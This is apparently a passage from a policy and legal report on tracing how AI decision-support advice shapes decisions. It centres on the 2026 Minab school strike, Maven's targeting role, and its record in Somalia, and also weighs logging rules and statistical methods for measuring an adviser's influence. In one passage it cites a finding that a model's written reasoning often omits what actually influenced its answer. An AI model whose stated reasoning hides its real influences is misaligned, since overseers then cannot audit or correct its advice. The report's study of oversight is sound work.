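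The boundary between advisory software and weapons is not secure. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from the previous December, used the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The adopted version requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk! argues that this could cover parts of a network that are merely able to help identify or select a target, since the definition depends on what a system can do. A program that classifies buildings for a commander might later feed the same classifications to an autonomous drone, and could then count as a component of a weapon, at least when connected to the drone. The group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

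Blanchard and Bruun warn that a decision-support system can function as an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. But the September definition refers to what a system can do without intervention, so a program that cannot fire until somebody presses a button does not meet it, even if that person gives the decision little thought.

The exclusion matters because the draft elements contain requirements that the existing rules on advice lack. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the version under discussion in August required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability for autonomous weapons, as well as specific measures to ensure human judgement and control. If the final instrument keeps these requirements and the definition stays as it is, the instrument would oblige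 a State to be able to trace why a drone chose the warehouse, but would impose no such obligation for a program that persuaded a commander to choose it.

Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways to deal with decision support: include it in the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. Including it would be the quickest way to use the work already done on human control, but it could overload talks that took years to agree on a definition. A separate process could directly address over-reliance on advice, which the autonomous weapons talks are not designed to do. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) discusses a forum that the United Nations recently added on military uses of AI in general. Advisory systems fit that forum's subject better. For now, the same rules apply to the commander at the warehouse whether the advice came from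 a program or a captain.

### Which claims survive a missing trace?

The table applies each basis of responsibility to an attack in which nobody can establish which adviser influenced the commander.

| Basis | Who is reached | Mental element | Does untraceable influence defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility (Article 91, Protocol I) | The State | None for attribution, though on the American view a reasonable belief may mean that no rule was broken | No |
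| Precautions (Article 57, Protocol I) | Those who plan or decide, and the State through them | None as such, since the standard is what was feasible | No, but a lost record may hide what the planners could have known |
| Attacking civilians (Articles 8 and 30, Rome Statute) | Anyone who orders or carries out the attack | Intent and knowledge at the ICC; recklessness was enough in Galić | Not by itself, but lost advice may have been the only proof of what the accused knew |
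| Assisting a crime (Article 25, Rome Statute) | Advisers | Purpose of facilitating the crime at the ICC; knowledge at the Yugoslavia tribunal | Often, because the advice must have contributed |
| Command responsibility, military (Article 28) | Military commanders | Knew or "should have known" | No, but it fails if no subordinate committed a crime |
| Command responsibility, civilian (Article 28) | Civilian superiors | Knew or "consciously disregarded" clear information | No, with the same limit |
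| Dereliction of duty (Article 92, US military code) | Mainly service members, including advisers in uniform | Neglect is enough | No, if a specific duty belonged to a specific person |

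## What have inquiries into mistaken strikes established about the advice behind them?

Whether a legal claim over a mistaken attack succeeds depends on who had to check the target, what they could have checked and what they knew. These facts come from military investigations, courts, commissions and journalists with sources inside the armed forces. Two older cases, neither involving AI, show how much such inquiries can find out when the advice came from one person or from an ally.

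### One informant at Kunduz

In September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and got them stuck on a sandbank in a river. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the nearby German base, feared an attack on it. An Afghan informant told Klein's staff by telephone that everyone around the tankers was an insurgent. Infrared video from American aircraft showed people there but not who they were. Klein's staff went back to the informant at least seven times, and he always gave the same answer. Klein then had the aircraft bomb the tankers. Many of the people there were villagers who had come for free fuel. Estimates of the number killed differ widely, and Germany later paid the families of about 90.

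German federal prosecutors closed their criminal investigation in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed no civilians were present. Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the investigation was inadequate. In Hanan v. Germany (2021), the court unanimously rejected his complaint. The prosecutors had the infrared video and recordings of the radio traffic with the aircrew. Both were made before anyone knew the outcome, and they supported Klein's account of what he had believed. The court did not rule on whether the attack was lawful.

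Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a compensation claim in 2016, holding that the German law on officials' liability does not cover military operations abroad. It added that Klein had not breached his duties in any case, since he had used the reconnaissance available to him and had no objective sign that civilians were present.

The influence of advice was unusually easy to trace at Kunduz, but tracing it did not make anyone liable. Neither court had to establish why the informant was wrong. All seven confirmations came from this one informant, so they deserve less weight than they seem to have had. Asking him again might have caught a change on the ground or a slip in translation, but not a mistake or a lie that he kept repeating.

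### An ally's intelligence at Hawija

In June 2015, Dutch F-16s flying as part of a US-led coalition attacked an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up, wrecking the surrounding district and killing at least 70 civilians. The United States had supplied the intelligence on the target.

A Dutch commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended on American intelligence and lacked the means to check it. Dutch officers could refuse a target, but important information about civilians living near the factory had not reached them, so the right to refuse gave those civilians little protection.

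The commission could establish what the Dutch had received and what they had failed to ask. It had no power to make the United States open its files, so it could not fully reconstruct what American analysts had known. Dutch records were incomplete too. The defence ministry had said video of the aftermath no longer existed, but found footage at an air base some weeks after the report came out.

Klein could at least telephone his source, but the Dutch had only an ally's conclusions. An officer who receives a recommendation from software often has only a conclusion too, unless the software also displays the evidence and its date.

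### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab took place on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US-Israeli war with Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Just Security describes satellite images that show the school being separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. A fence went up, the watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

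There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missile. Munitions experts matched photographs of fragments to the Tomahawk cruise missile, and a geolocated video showed a Tomahawk hitting the base next door on the same day. The United States is the only party to the war known to use Tomahawks. But President Trump at first blamed Iran. In early summer he said "I don't think it was us", according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, noted in its record of the attack that by June the United States had still not officially admitted harming civilians. The United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

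The number of deaths is still disputed, although the range has narrowed. Iranian state media variously reported 168 dead, at least 175 dead, and 168 children and 14 teachers dead. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. Airwars then found independent sources for all but a few of the people the prosecutor had named. Its record now lists at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported the same two figures, though a separate UN communication in July had cited information that at least 168 people died. The lower figures are more reliable because they came after DNA testing and are based on named victims.

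Accounts also differ on the number of missiles and the time between them. The UN mission counted two and Airwars at least two, while Just Security, the Los Angeles Times and a spokesman for Iran's education ministry counted three. The interval matters more for the law than the number. A teacher who survived said the second missile hit less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had time to move pupils into a prayer room and call their parents before the second missile hit the room. If the teacher is right, nobody could have learned anything from the first impact in time to stop the second. If several minutes passed, investigators have to ask whether anyone was watching and whether the later missiles could still have been diverted.

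### How the explanation changed

In March, several news organisations reported the first explanations, from a preliminary military inquiry. The inquiry found that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the US armed forces, still labelled the building as part of the base in an old database entry. It also found that officers at Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the campaign, used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

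Other early accounts differed somewhat. One person told the Washington Post that the building had been on the target list as a factory and that someone had approved it. A second person mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or planners had mistaken the school for it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 11 March. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military then opened a formal investigation, which would take months and include interviews with everyone from planners and commanders to the people who fired.

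People asked about AI's role from the start. The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and helps staff choose and plan strikes. Maven also draws on Anthropic's language model Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It also reported that Claude was used with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

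A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who rejected the AI explanation. They said the compound came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed changes in the images and public information about the school. They described AI as mostly a tool for finding unknown or moving targets, and a naval base is neither. Albergotti argued that software might well have prevented the disaster, because a simple internet search would have found the school.

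This account was well informed about normal practice, but parts of it described what reviewers would usually have done rather than what they did in February. It was also hard to reconcile with what the Pentagon was telling others. In May, Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the military had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

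By July, two further reports had made the database explanation more damaging. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays both. The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed the changes in Minab in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached a commander. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old.

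If that age is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the school had been separate from the base for at least three years. Their age would then not explain the error, because a careful look could have revealed the fence and the sports field. Albergotti's sources called these changes subtle, while Just Security considers them strong visual markers of a school. Publishing the image the planners used would settle much of this disagreement.

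In the second report, three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes the warnings as alerts inside the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets. In March it had seemed that an outdated entry misled the planners, but on CNN's account they had been alerted that entries might be outdated.

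In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it among the sites to attack on the first day. Bloomberg also reported that some CENTCOM staff had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, and that work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced their role. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the investigation and stresses that Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision.

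The accounts from March and September contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. Both say the mistake began with the wrong label, but they disagree about whether the software mattered afterwards. Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, since they had worked on the review, while Albergotti's were mostly explaining how such lists usually come about. But all of these people spoke anonymously, and some may have had an interest in who was blamed. A CENTCOM officer may prefer to blame the DIA's database or Maven, and an intelligence official may prefer to blame CENTCOM's haste. Several news organisations also reported the same preliminary inquiry, so their reports count as one source.

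Reports conflict on what the language model did. The Decoder states that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets. Neither report shows that Claude contributed to selecting the school.

### From the database to the commander

The table follows the target from the building itself to the order to fire.

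| Link | What has become public | Where it comes from | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | It became a school between 2013 and 2016 | Satellite images described by Just Security | Well, since others can check the images |
| Database | The DIA entry still labelled it military | Preliminary inquiry, through several news organisations | Fairly well, though the entry is unpublished |
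| Analyst | Someone noted the changes in 2019 in an unconnected tool | Los Angeles Times, through The Decoder | One report, with specific detail |
| Warnings | Staff ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence | Three CNN sources, through The New Arab | One report, and unclear whether an alert concerned this site |
| Software | Maven recommended the site for the first day | Bloomberg, through EconoTimes | People involved in the review, but no published output |
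| Targeting staff | Some trusted Maven too much | Bloomberg, through EconoTimes | A general judgement that identifies nobody |
| Lawyer | US doctrine puts a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process | Just Security | Nothing public about what any lawyer read or advised |
| Commander | Someone had approved the target | One Washington Post source, through The Philadelphia Inquirer | Nothing public about who approved it or what that person saw |

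The oldest events are the best documented and the last few days are the least, so the public knows more about what an analyst typed in 2019 than about what a lawyer or a commander read in February 2026. Leaks may partly explain this, because officials can discuss a failing database more easily than a colleague's decision.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very probably right, since US doctrine leaves the decision to strike with commanders. But his remark does not address the dispute about Maven, which concerns what that person and the staff were relying on.

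"Target vetting", an optional process that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, might have prevented the mistaken strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting for this one.

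### Did the database, the software or the staff fail?

Just Security suggests that if Maven took in the old label without a step to verify it, the program did not create the error but may have "laundered" it by making it look like a confident analytical finding. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified a school is too narrow, because such systems can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

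Both suggestions are plausible and fit Bloomberg's account. But neither is evidence about Minab unless someone can show that staff would have treated the same label differently without the software. Planners have made similar mistakes before. Just Security cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly happened because of an outdated map. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

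The military's target file for the site could distinguish between the explanations, because it should show when officers first approved the site as a target. If they approved it years before the war, Maven passed on an old human error and perhaps moved the site up the list. If no approved file existed until Maven proposed the site, the software contributed more to the mistake.

If somebody saved the version of Maven in use that day and the data it ran on, investigators could also run it again on the same data, and then once more with the label changed to "school". If the site dropped off the list, the software had worked as designed on a false input. If Maven still recommended the site, perhaps because it was close to the base, the software had a fault of its own. A third run could include the 2019 note, to test whether connecting the databases would have been enough.

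It is harder to prove that staff trusted the software too much, because people who skip checks out of haste look the same as people who skip them out of trust in a program. Comparing how often staff re-verified targets from different sources would help. Suppose 200 of the first-day targets carried an alert about old intelligence, 100 of them recommended by Maven and 100 proposed by officers. If staff re-verified 60 of the officers' targets but only 10 of Maven's, they probably trusted the software too much. If they re-verified 10 of each, the more likely cause is haste, which would have done the same damage with any source of targets. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups were otherwise similar.

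The pace of the campaign makes haste a serious possibility. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the targets long before, so this figure does not show how much attention each one got. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their programmers intended and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. If so, the commanders who chose the pace bear more of the responsibility than a dispute between "human error" and "AI error" suggests.

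More than one explanation may be true. The school might have survived if the DIA had corrected the label, if staff had acted on an alert, or if someone had vetted the target. In that case, a fault in the database does not clear the people who could have caught it.

### Mistake or war crime?

EconoTimes reported that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building. Just Security concluded that a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Both may be right, since the mission addressed whether there were grounds to believe a crime had been committed, while Just Security addressed whether a prosecution would succeed.

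One difference is the standard of proof. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is roughly what the International Criminal Court requires for an arrest warrant, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A second difference may be the mental element. Just Security applied the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge. Under the wider reading of the law of war, which includes recklessness, a force that attacks a fixed site after ignoring warnings about old intelligence is much closer to committing a crime.

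Just Security wrote while the military inquiry was still preliminary and had reported only that a database entry was out of date. It allowed for a different conclusion if evidence emerged that commanders had received specific warnings of the misclassification. CNN's report partly supplies that evidence, but an alert that an entry is old does not tell anyone that the building is a school. If the platform attached the same alert to thousands of entries, dismissing one shows carelessness about the whole list. A prosecutor would have a far stronger case, though only for recklessness, if a named officer overrode an alert that singled out the Minab site.

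There is much less dispute about the duty to take precautions. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody had deliberately targeted children. Just Security likewise considers it very hard to defend the failure to verify a fixed site that anyone could view in commercial images. Later reports have only strengthened the case against the United States on this point, whichever adviser the staff were following.

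### The unpublished inquiry

The investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. An official attributed the delay since then to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers. That is a reasonable ground for a longer inquiry, but the Pentagon could still have published what it already knew about the strike itself. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress had written to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Albergotti noted that they asked how far the military had used AI in Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the school strike as a war crime. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings themselves, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth and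 asked for a release date by the 26th.

Two days after Crow's letter, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. By early December the Pentagon had apparently still not published its findings, so every statement about Maven's part in the strike rests on leaks or inference.

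Little is public about changes to targeting procedure either. ProPublica found that, the year before the strike, the Trump administration had stalled a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian deaths. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it will revive the plan or make target vetting compulsory. The DIA's main target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had already reported long-standing problems.

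The announced changes mostly add software. After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon presented an initiative for AI agents. In 2026, the deputy defence secretary wrote to Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it a permanent place across the armed forces.

Some targeting experts want a program to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This is a good idea because a public map would be a separate source, which the planners at Minab apparently lacked. But the program would add another alert, and CNN's sources say that staff already ignored alerts from the platform. The check would protect a school only if an unresolved anomaly kept the target off the list, and it would need people to resolve the anomalies. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times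 that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

### Maven's earlier record in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether software like Maven makes such errors more or less common. Shabibi (2026) looked for an answer in Somalia, where the United States had long been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab. Airwars published the study, *Maven's dawn*, with The Intercept in November. The Pentagon started Project Maven to train programs to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, these programs arrived at a base in Somalia in December 2017.

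Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, using Airwars's records of strikes attributed to the United States. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
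| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and about 19 to the increase in deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to both increases, since its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

The comparison cannot show that Maven raised the number of deaths. In 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. His administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths without any software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare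 strikes that used Maven with those that did not, and he acknowledges that the data cannot isolate its role. The death counts are also minimums that depend on local reporting, which may have changed over the four years.

The study is more useful against the opposite claim, which Palantir made to Airwars and The Intercept, that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Deaths per strike in Somalia rose, whereas they might have fallen if the early programs had made strikes much more precise. Even that is weak evidence, because looser rules could have hidden an improvement. The first Maven models were also poor. By Manson's account, they detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent, so their record is little guide to the system that the military used in Iran.

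Shabibi also describes a single attack in which the software's influence is much clearer. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Without Maven, the commander would probably not have attacked the vehicle at that moment. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's part only seven years later, from Manson's book.

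## Which records would show an adviser's influence, and what do present rules require?

To trace an adviser's influence, an investigator needs to know what the adviser recommended and what the decision-maker did with the recommendation. If somebody saved Maven's output from the first morning of the Iran war, the Pentagon could show whether the program recommended the school in Minab as a target, but not how the targeting staff responded to the output. Software can save its recommendations automatically. Their effect is recorded only if a person writes something down while deciding, which hardly any rule requires.

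### Logs under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs are meant to help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the Act sets no minimum content for most systems. A supplier could arguably comply with a log that records errors and updates but omits the recommendation an official saw.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Logs for these systems must show when somebody used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. These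 rules are the closest the Act comes to requiring a record of how people used advice. For high-risk systems in general, Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers stay alert to automation bias and override the output, but nobody has to record whether they overrode it.

Suppliers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. That minimum would have been long enough for the Copilot search in Birmingham, which came to light after four months, but not for the Dutch benefits scandal, which took years to emerge.

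None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then must comply by 2 August 2030. Clinic licensing is not on the list, so the clinic's regulator would not have to keep logs even then.

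The EU AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. *Recital 24* justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that international law already governs defence. But the law of war contains no general duty to record what advisers recommended to a commander.

### Civilian rules in Canada, Britain and the United States

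The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in administrative decisions about individual clients. So it would cover the clinic's model if a Canadian federal body used the model to assess a licence. The directive does not cover systems that support policy decisions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

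The directive's 2023 version, which the government amended in June 2025, requires departments to document decisions and to keep the data a system uses and generates traceable. They must also keep every released version of proprietary software, so that an investigator or a court can have it tested. Few other rules make it possible to rerun a system. A department that used a language model running on the developer's servers would struggle to comply, because developers seldom hand over the weights of their commercial models.

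Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes what the tool does, how it fits into the decision process and how staff review its output. The clinic's owner could learn from this general description that the regulator used a model, but would learn nothing about the day of the suspension.

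In the United States, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies therefore have to judge how much the output influences their decisions to know whether the safeguards apply, but the memorandum does not require agencies to measure that influence.

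American rules on federal records bear more directly on the clinic's lost session. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies, in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, that prompts and outputs are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business. Text that stays only on a company's platform may not be a record, nor may rough drafts that the author never circulates. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to make a later record, as soon as the later one exists.

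If the inspector had worked for a US federal agency, losing the session could have been lawful because it stayed on the developer's platform, nobody else received the first draft, and the finished report replaced both. The agency would not have had to preserve the model, because unmodified commercial software is not a federal record.

An agency can choose to keep more. For example, the National Archives says an agency could require staff who answer freedom of information requests to file the prompts they used to search for documents. An inspectorate could make the same rule for prompts used to draft findings. King County, the local government for the Seattle area, already treats prompts and outputs on county business as public records.

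### What armed forces have promised

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles that require its AI to be "traceable", which it defined as staff having an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a similar principle of explainability and traceability. A force could satisfy both principles by documenting a program thoroughly, even if nobody saved the recommendations it made on the day of a strike.

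US Army guidance on records goes further, requiring system owners to capture and manage both the records that AI generates and the prompts it is given (U.S. Army, 2025). This would preserve what an officer asked and what the system returned, but not what the officer thought of the answer.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems and to preserve logs and the models' written reasoning. The logs would be more reliable evidence than the written reasoning, since Chen and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer.

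| Rule | Does it preserve the system's output? | Does it record the effect on the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly, in logs, from December 2027 | No, except who verified a biometric match |
| Canada's directive | Yes, and the software version | No |
| UK transparency standard | No, it describes the tool | Only how the tool is meant to be used |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not specifically | No |
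| National Archives guidance | If staff save it and use it officially | No |
| Pentagon and NATO principles | Not specifically | No |
| US Army records guidance | Yes | No |

### Views written before the advice arrives

A decision-maker's own notes could show the effect of advice if she started them before reading it. The head of the clinic's regulator would first look at the inspector's photographs and visit notes and write down how likely she thought it was that patients were in danger. She would then read the recommendations one at a time and note any change in her estimate.

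Psychologists who study advice turn such notes into a number, the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose the head starts at 40 percent, the model's output puts the danger at 90 percent, and she moves to 70. She moved 30 of a possible 50 points, so she gave the model's output a weight of 0.6. If she then reads the lawyer's advice and stays at 70, that advice did not change her estimate. An investigator would learn more from these figures than from the signed file and all three recommendations.

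The figures depend partly on the order in which she reads the advice, because the first adviser has the most opportunity to change her estimate. A regulator would therefore have to vary the order between cases. She might also write a careless first estimate, or change it later to look independent, though a time stamp would make changing it harder. People in these experiments usually give their own first opinion more weight than it deserves, so an official who has to commit herself early may become too slow to accept good advice. That risk seems worth taking for a decision as serious as closing a clinic.

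The advisers should do the same. If the inspector records a judgement before opening the model, and the lawyer, before seeing anyone's conclusion, records what evidence he has tested, their agreement becomes real corroboration. Such a record would also have meant the inspector didn't have to remember whether the judgement of danger came before the draft.

### Labels on claims and drafts

After Curveball, the American intelligence agencies had a strong reason to label their sources. A directive first issued in 2007 requires analysts to cite the sources for the reports they circulate and describe how reliable those sources are. An analyst can then see when four reports all rely on one man and avoid counting them as independent evidence.

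Labels of this kind would suit ordinary administration too. In the Birmingham police report, the invented football match would have been labelled "Copilot search, 5 September", and somebody would probably have looked the match up. In a target file, a commander would learn more from "military: database entry, images from 2019" than from "military". The label has to stay attached when someone copies the claim into a new document, which is the point where the source was lost in Birmingham.

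A simpler version of the same idea is to have authors declare when they use AI in drafts. Word-processing software should mark pasted or generated text as it is added, so that declarations don't depend on the author's memory. The marks will miss a phrase that the inspector read on one screen and typed on another. A regulator that wants honest declarations also has to permit some uses of AI.

### What a rerun can establish

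*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes what an audit could do if every adviser left a perfect record. Its system is for groups of AI agents and robots. Each agent signs every message it sends and cites the messages it acted on, and the system seals the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. After an accident, the system discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, then reruns the incident without the suspected causes to see whether the accident still happens.

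The audit gives each cause a degree of responsibility. In simple cases this is one divided by the smallest number of actions, including that one, that somebody would have had to remove together to prevent the outcome. Applied to the clinic, the degree depends on what the head required:

| What the head required | Inspector | Lawyer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one recommendation | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
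| Any two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The inspector's and at least one other | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row gives a ranking, which the NESS test could not. The numbers in that row are not shares of blame and need not add up to one.

In tests on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the system correctly assigned no blame, whereas language models asked to judge the same accidents assigned blame every time. But Du and Chen assume that all influence passes through the recorded channel and that the components can be run again exactly. A remark made in a corridor isn't recorded, and nobody can rerun the head of a regulator to discover which row of the table applied to her.

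The inspector's model is better suited to a rerun. If the regulator had kept the model version and the full prompt, a rerun on its own server could reproduce the output exactly. A rerun on the developer's servers would give only a statistical answer, though that can still be useful evidence.

### Withholding advice at random

A regulator can measure the average influence of advice by withholding the system's output from the decision-maker in a random half of cases, much as a drug trial gives the drug to only some patients, chosen at random. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a computer-generated risk assessment for only some arrested people. Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that providing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

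Suppose the clinic's regulator ran such a trial, and the head suspended 60 percent of clinics when she saw the model's advice and 45 percent when she did not. The advice therefore raised the suspension rate by 15 percentage points on average. But the owner of one suspended clinic wants to know whether the head would have left that clinic open without the advice.

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 how to use such figures to put bounds on the answer to the owner's question. Let *a* be the suspension rate with advice and *b* the rate without it. The chance that a suspension made with advice depended on the advice is at least (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*, or zero if that is negative. It is at most (1 − *b*) ÷ *a*, or one if that is greater than one. Here the bounds are 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25 percent, and 0.55 ÷ 0.60, or about 92 percent.

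The bounds are so far apart because the same two rates fit very different groups of clinics. For example, 100 clinics could be sorted by what the head would do about each one with the advice and without it.

| | Suspended either way | Suspended only with advice | Suspended only without advice | Left open either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice never dissuades her | 45 | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Advice dissuades her as often as the rates allow | 5 | 55 | 40 | 0 |

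In both rows, the head suspends 60 clinics with advice and 45 without. In the top row, 15 of the 60 suspensions (25 percent) depended on the advice. In the bottom row, 55 of the 60 did, and the advice also prevented 40 other suspensions. The trial cannot distinguish the two rows because nobody sees the head decide about the same clinic both with and without advice.

The advice presumably dissuades her at times, since the model sometimes recommends leaving a clinic open. The regulator could narrow the range by also running the model in the withheld cases, without showing her its recommendations, and comparing only the cases in which it recommended suspension. If she suspended 90 percent of those clinics when she saw the recommendation and 60 percent when she did not, the bounds would be 33 and 44 percent.

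Even an exact figure describes a group. If it is 25 percent, the trial does not show whether the clinic that sues is one of the 15 suspended because of the advice or one of the 45 that would have been suspended anyway. A court that asks whether the advice probably made the difference would reject all 60 claims, although 15 of them are true. Unless other evidence helps, the lower bound on the probability that the advice made the difference exceeds one half only when advice more than doubles the suspension rate. Some American courts have applied the same threshold in drug lawsuits, requiring claimants to show that a drug more than doubled the risk of their injury. Details of the case can give a better estimate than the group average. For example, she would probably have suspended a clinic with contaminated injections without the advice.

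With 100 cases in each half of the trial, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a small regulator might need years to learn much. The trial would also understate the model's influence if inspectors kept drafting with the same model, because its output would still reach the head through their reports. To measure the full influence, the regulator would have to withhold the model from the inspectors in the same cases.

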